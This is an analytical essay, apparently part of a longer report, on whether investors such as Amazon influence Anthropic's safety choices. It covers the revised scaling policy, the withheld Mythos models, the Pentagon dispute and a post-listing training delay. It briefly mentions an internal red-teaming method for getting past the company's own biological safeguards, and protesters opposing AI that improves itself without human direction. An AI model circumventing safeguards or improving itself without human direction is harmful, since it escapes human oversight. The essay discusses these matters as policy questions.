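The staff did not attempt a formal legal or economic analysis or assess whether anyone had broken the law. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as FTC chair, was more critical. In the week of Anthropic's listing, she told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. The FTC has had new leadership since the change of president in January 2025, and the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the report's significance uncertain.

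Both regulators relied on information the companies had supplied by September 2024. By then Amazon had invested $4 billion, and Anthropic had not yet made the $110 billion commitment that now accounts for much of its dependence on Amazon.

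## Has investors' money changed Anthropic's safety decisions?

Amazon has no votes, so it cannot overrule the trustees. But some AI safety writers also worry that investors who put in billions will get their way whether or not they can vote.

### Would investors fund a company that might stop?

One of Stein-Perlman's readers argued in 2024 that Amazon and Google would hardly have invested billions in a company free to stop developing AI for months or years. A company that did so would fall so far behind its rivals that it would in effect have left the industry, and its shares might become worthless. The reader concluded that the two investors probably had more power over Anthropic than its trustees or staff did, whatever the charter said.

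The last step is weak. Amazon's decision to invest suggests that it thought a long pause unlikely, but that may be because it did not expect Anthropic's leaders and employees to want one. In that case, Amazon needed no power to prevent one. This explanation would still be a reason to doubt that Anthropic would stop if it had to.

Investors also knowingly buy into companies that may fail, if the possible return is high enough. At the offering price, Amazon's remaining notes were worth nearly 25 times what it had paid for them. An investor who foresaw such a return could have accepted a 95% chance of losing everything and still expected a profit. Amazon could not have known the return in advance, but it could afford to lose the $8 billion it committed in those years, which was only about 1% of its current annual revenue.

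That reply explains Amazon's behaviour in 2023 but is less useful for predicting what Amazon would do now, because the company may fight hard to keep a holding worth nearly thirty times the $8 billion it was willing to risk.

With Altman's return to OpenAI in mind, Stein-Perlman also warned against assuming that the people given power in an AI company's documents actually hold it. But it was mainly staff who brought Altman back, and other safety writers concluded that leaders and employees have far more real power than boards. Anthropic's researchers could likewise do more damage by resigning together than Amazon could by complaining. But employees who own shares would also lose money if the company stopped, so they may want what investors want even if no one presses them.

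Critics also point to the trustees. Two of the first five had a background in AI safety, and both left early. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left for his government post four months later. Neither reason suggests pressure from investors, and the trustees themselves were responsible for not replacing the two with other safety specialists. Anthropic still lists AI safety first among the fields of expertise it wants trustees to have. One current trustee, Bernanke, endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

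### Anthropic's case for staying in front

Dario Amodei argues that Anthropic can make the whole industry safer only if it succeeds commercially. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this the "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

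On this view, Amazon's money serves the safety mission because it pays for the computing power that keeps Anthropic at the front. Amodei concedes that there is a "real tension", since a leading company also speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this makes it harder to justify every step to stay ahead.

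Nate Soares, a co-author of the book that Bernanke endorsed, writes online as So8res. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) is unsure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But Soares argues that a company that chooses to do so must also do everything it can to change the circumstances that seem to force the choice. This is a criticism of racing in general, and it would apply equally if Anthropic had never taken Amazon's money.

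Amodei's evidence is a list, posted on 21 October 2026, of nine decisions from the past year that lost Anthropic money or market position. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it includes biological safeguards so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Amodei also listed the refusal to sell to companies controlled from China. He chose the items himself, but several of them did hurt Anthropic's business.

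Five days later Anthropic published its registration statement. Mowshowitz thought it played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, so that investors would see a company with a great mission that was otherwise as normal as possible. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) called the same document extraordinary, since few companies tell buyers of their stock that their technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Both readings are fair, because the warnings are strong for a stock-market filing but mild for a company whose chief executive puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

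If Mowshowitz is right, the prospect of selling shares affected how Anthropic talked about safety. Three decisions from 2026 are the best test of whether investors have affected what it does.

### The revised Responsible Scaling Policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's own set of rules for testing and safeguarding its models. In it, Anthropic had committed to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks, even if no other company did the same. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the third version, from February 2026.

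In October, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, included this change in a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's reply. Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine matters better, but defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility.

Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. One goal from February 2026 was to build an in-house method of getting past its chemical and biological safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. The work is useful, but Anthropic can revise these goals when it likes, so they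 do not replace a promise to stop.

The revision lost Anthropic some credibility with people who had taken the promise seriously, and it removed a rule that critics could have held the company to. It did not reduce Anthropic's revenue.

No public evidence shows that an investor asked for the change, but it came in the same month as a funding round, and new investors had good reason to prefer a company that had not promised to stop. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. At that point the board included Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected, and Anthropic did not announce that the Trust's appointees were a majority until two months later. Venture investors therefore had a more direct way to influence the decision than Amazon, which had no part in electing Razavi.

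Competition is the simplest explanation, because a promise to stop alone puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when its rivals keep going. Amodei has argued that democratic governments and the industry should set the pace of AI together, and Mowshowitz took the registration statement to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. The "flexibility" Amodei wanted was probably the freedom to continue while others did.

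### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic first had its Mythos models in February 2026. They were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic released one version, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The trustees reportedly encouraged this limited release. Constantin reports that general release came in June, when Anthropic had stronger safeguards.

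Amodei estimated that Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is plausible. The company said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, was nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting flaws, so Anthropic could not have kept that lead for long.

Any investors who wanted the fastest possible release had reason to object when Anthropic held the models back, but the delay does not seem to have put investors off. During the roughly four months in which Anthropic held back its best product, investors offered to buy in at more than twice its February valuation, and Amazon signed its April deal. However, investors could see that the delay was temporary, and having built a model too dangerous to release was also good publicity for Anthropic.

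Anthropic may also have given up less by this decision than it appears. It was short of computing capacity that spring and would have struggled to serve a large new model to everyone. No source shows that this influenced the decision. Mowshowitz means this kind of explanation when he says that other considerations, not always visible to the public, sometimes forced Anthropic's decisions.

### The Pentagon dispute

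Anthropic refused to give the US government permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump responded by saying he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

Anthropic went to court, and in August a federal district court largely agreed with it, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its registration statement that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" even if it won, and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand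 extra protection in their contracts.

This is the strongest of the three cases for Anthropic's independence. The company gave up government business and risked losing private customers to keep two limits on how its models were used. Amazon had reasons to want a settlement because it sells cloud services to the government and earns fees when its customers use Claude. It has not been established whether Amazon pressed Anthropic to settle, but if it did, Anthropic still refused to drop the limits.

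Anthropic also had its own reasons to hold out. Many of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and if it had given way on autonomous weapons, it might have lost researchers it could not easily replace by spending money. Amodei counts the dispute among the nine costly decisions, and acknowledges that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for any of them.

Jassy's contact with the government in June was separate from this dispute. It concerned the security of Anthropic's newest models, according to Nashville Herald's *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models*. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) wrongly calls Jassy a member of Anthropic's board, which makes it look as if a director acted against the company.

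In the June episode, Amazon damaged its own investment by raising a safety problem. This does not fit the usual fear that investors will push for faster releases and weaker safeguards, though Amazon's motives may have been mixed because it sells competing models.

### The delay after the listing

Anthropic tested investors' patience again on 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, when Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and make the model's behaviour match human intentions more closely. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in the general release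 of new advanced models.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it paused the release. This contradicted predictions that investors would punish any delay. Amazon also gained, because the value of its stake rises by about $1.9 billion for every dollar added to Anthropic's share price.

But six weeks is much shorter than the pause of months or years that the critics had in mind. Amodei wrote in the same essay that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. Investors who heard both statements could reasonably conclude that a long pause was still unlikely. The rise in the share price shows that they will tolerate a short delay, and perhaps that they value a reputation for care.

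Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. The delay weakens that conclusion, because Anthropic did so, though only briefly.

### Amazon, rivals and the need for money

At least three kinds of commercial pressure could push Anthropic to take more risk, though safety writers often treat them as one. Amazon could ask for something, and Anthropic might agree because it relies on Amazon's chips and promised funding. Rivals could take Anthropic's customers if it moved too slowly. And Anthropic could need so much capital that it had to keep investors in general happy.

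Anthropic could reduce Amazon's influence by buying more of its computing power elsewhere, but it would still face pressure from rivals such as OpenAI. A legal limit on how fast all developers can advance their AI would ease that pressure but would not change Amazon's contracts.

Much of the recent criticism of Anthropic is about competition. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September over safety concerns. Mowshowitz interprets the registration statement to mean that this kind of self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without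 it. Amazon would profit if the plan worked, but Anthropic would face the same rivals even if Amazon had never invested.

Amazon may even have less interest in the race than Anthropic does. It has also invested in OpenAI, so it can profit whichever of the two is ahead. A slowdown that applied to both would cost Amazon money, but Amazon would not have to fear one investment falling behind the other.

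The need for capital has changed most. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public and still had $131 billion. That would cover its commitments for the following year almost twice, before counting the proceeds of the listing. Anthropic would also keep earning money from its existing models while it delayed a new one. It can therefore afford to pause for several months, but a pause of several years would be much harder to afford, because its largest bills come later and customers would move to newer models.

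The three pressures are hard to separate because each adds to the next. Competition makes Anthropic buy more computing power, which requires more capital, and Amazon supplies both. Anthropic's stated need for "flexibility" is equally consistent with a fear of OpenAI, a fear of running out of money and a wish to please Amazon.

The evidence that could distinguish them is mostly private. Amazon has a right to consult Anthropic's managers, and nobody outside the two companies knows what Amazon tells them. Neither the trust agreement nor the investors' rights agreement was public when loops wrote about them in October. Amazon could also influence Anthropic without leaving any record, because Anthropic's managers know without being told that Amazon would dislike a long pause.

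The new scaling policy, the decision to hold back Mythos and the break with the Pentagon all date from early 2026, so Anthropic had the same investors and the same need for money in all three cases. It gave up a safety commitment in the first and accepted a commercial cost in the other two. If Amazon or other investors had simply been dictating Anthropic's safety decisions, all three would probably have gone the way that made the most money.

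The cases differ in how much Anthropic stood to lose. Holding back Mythos meant a few months' delay, and the Pentagon dispute mainly put one group of customers at risk. A promise to stop, alone and for as long as necessary, could have ruined the company. This pattern fits the critics' original argument better than it first seems to, because they claimed only that investors would not accept a long pause, which Anthropic has not yet attempted.
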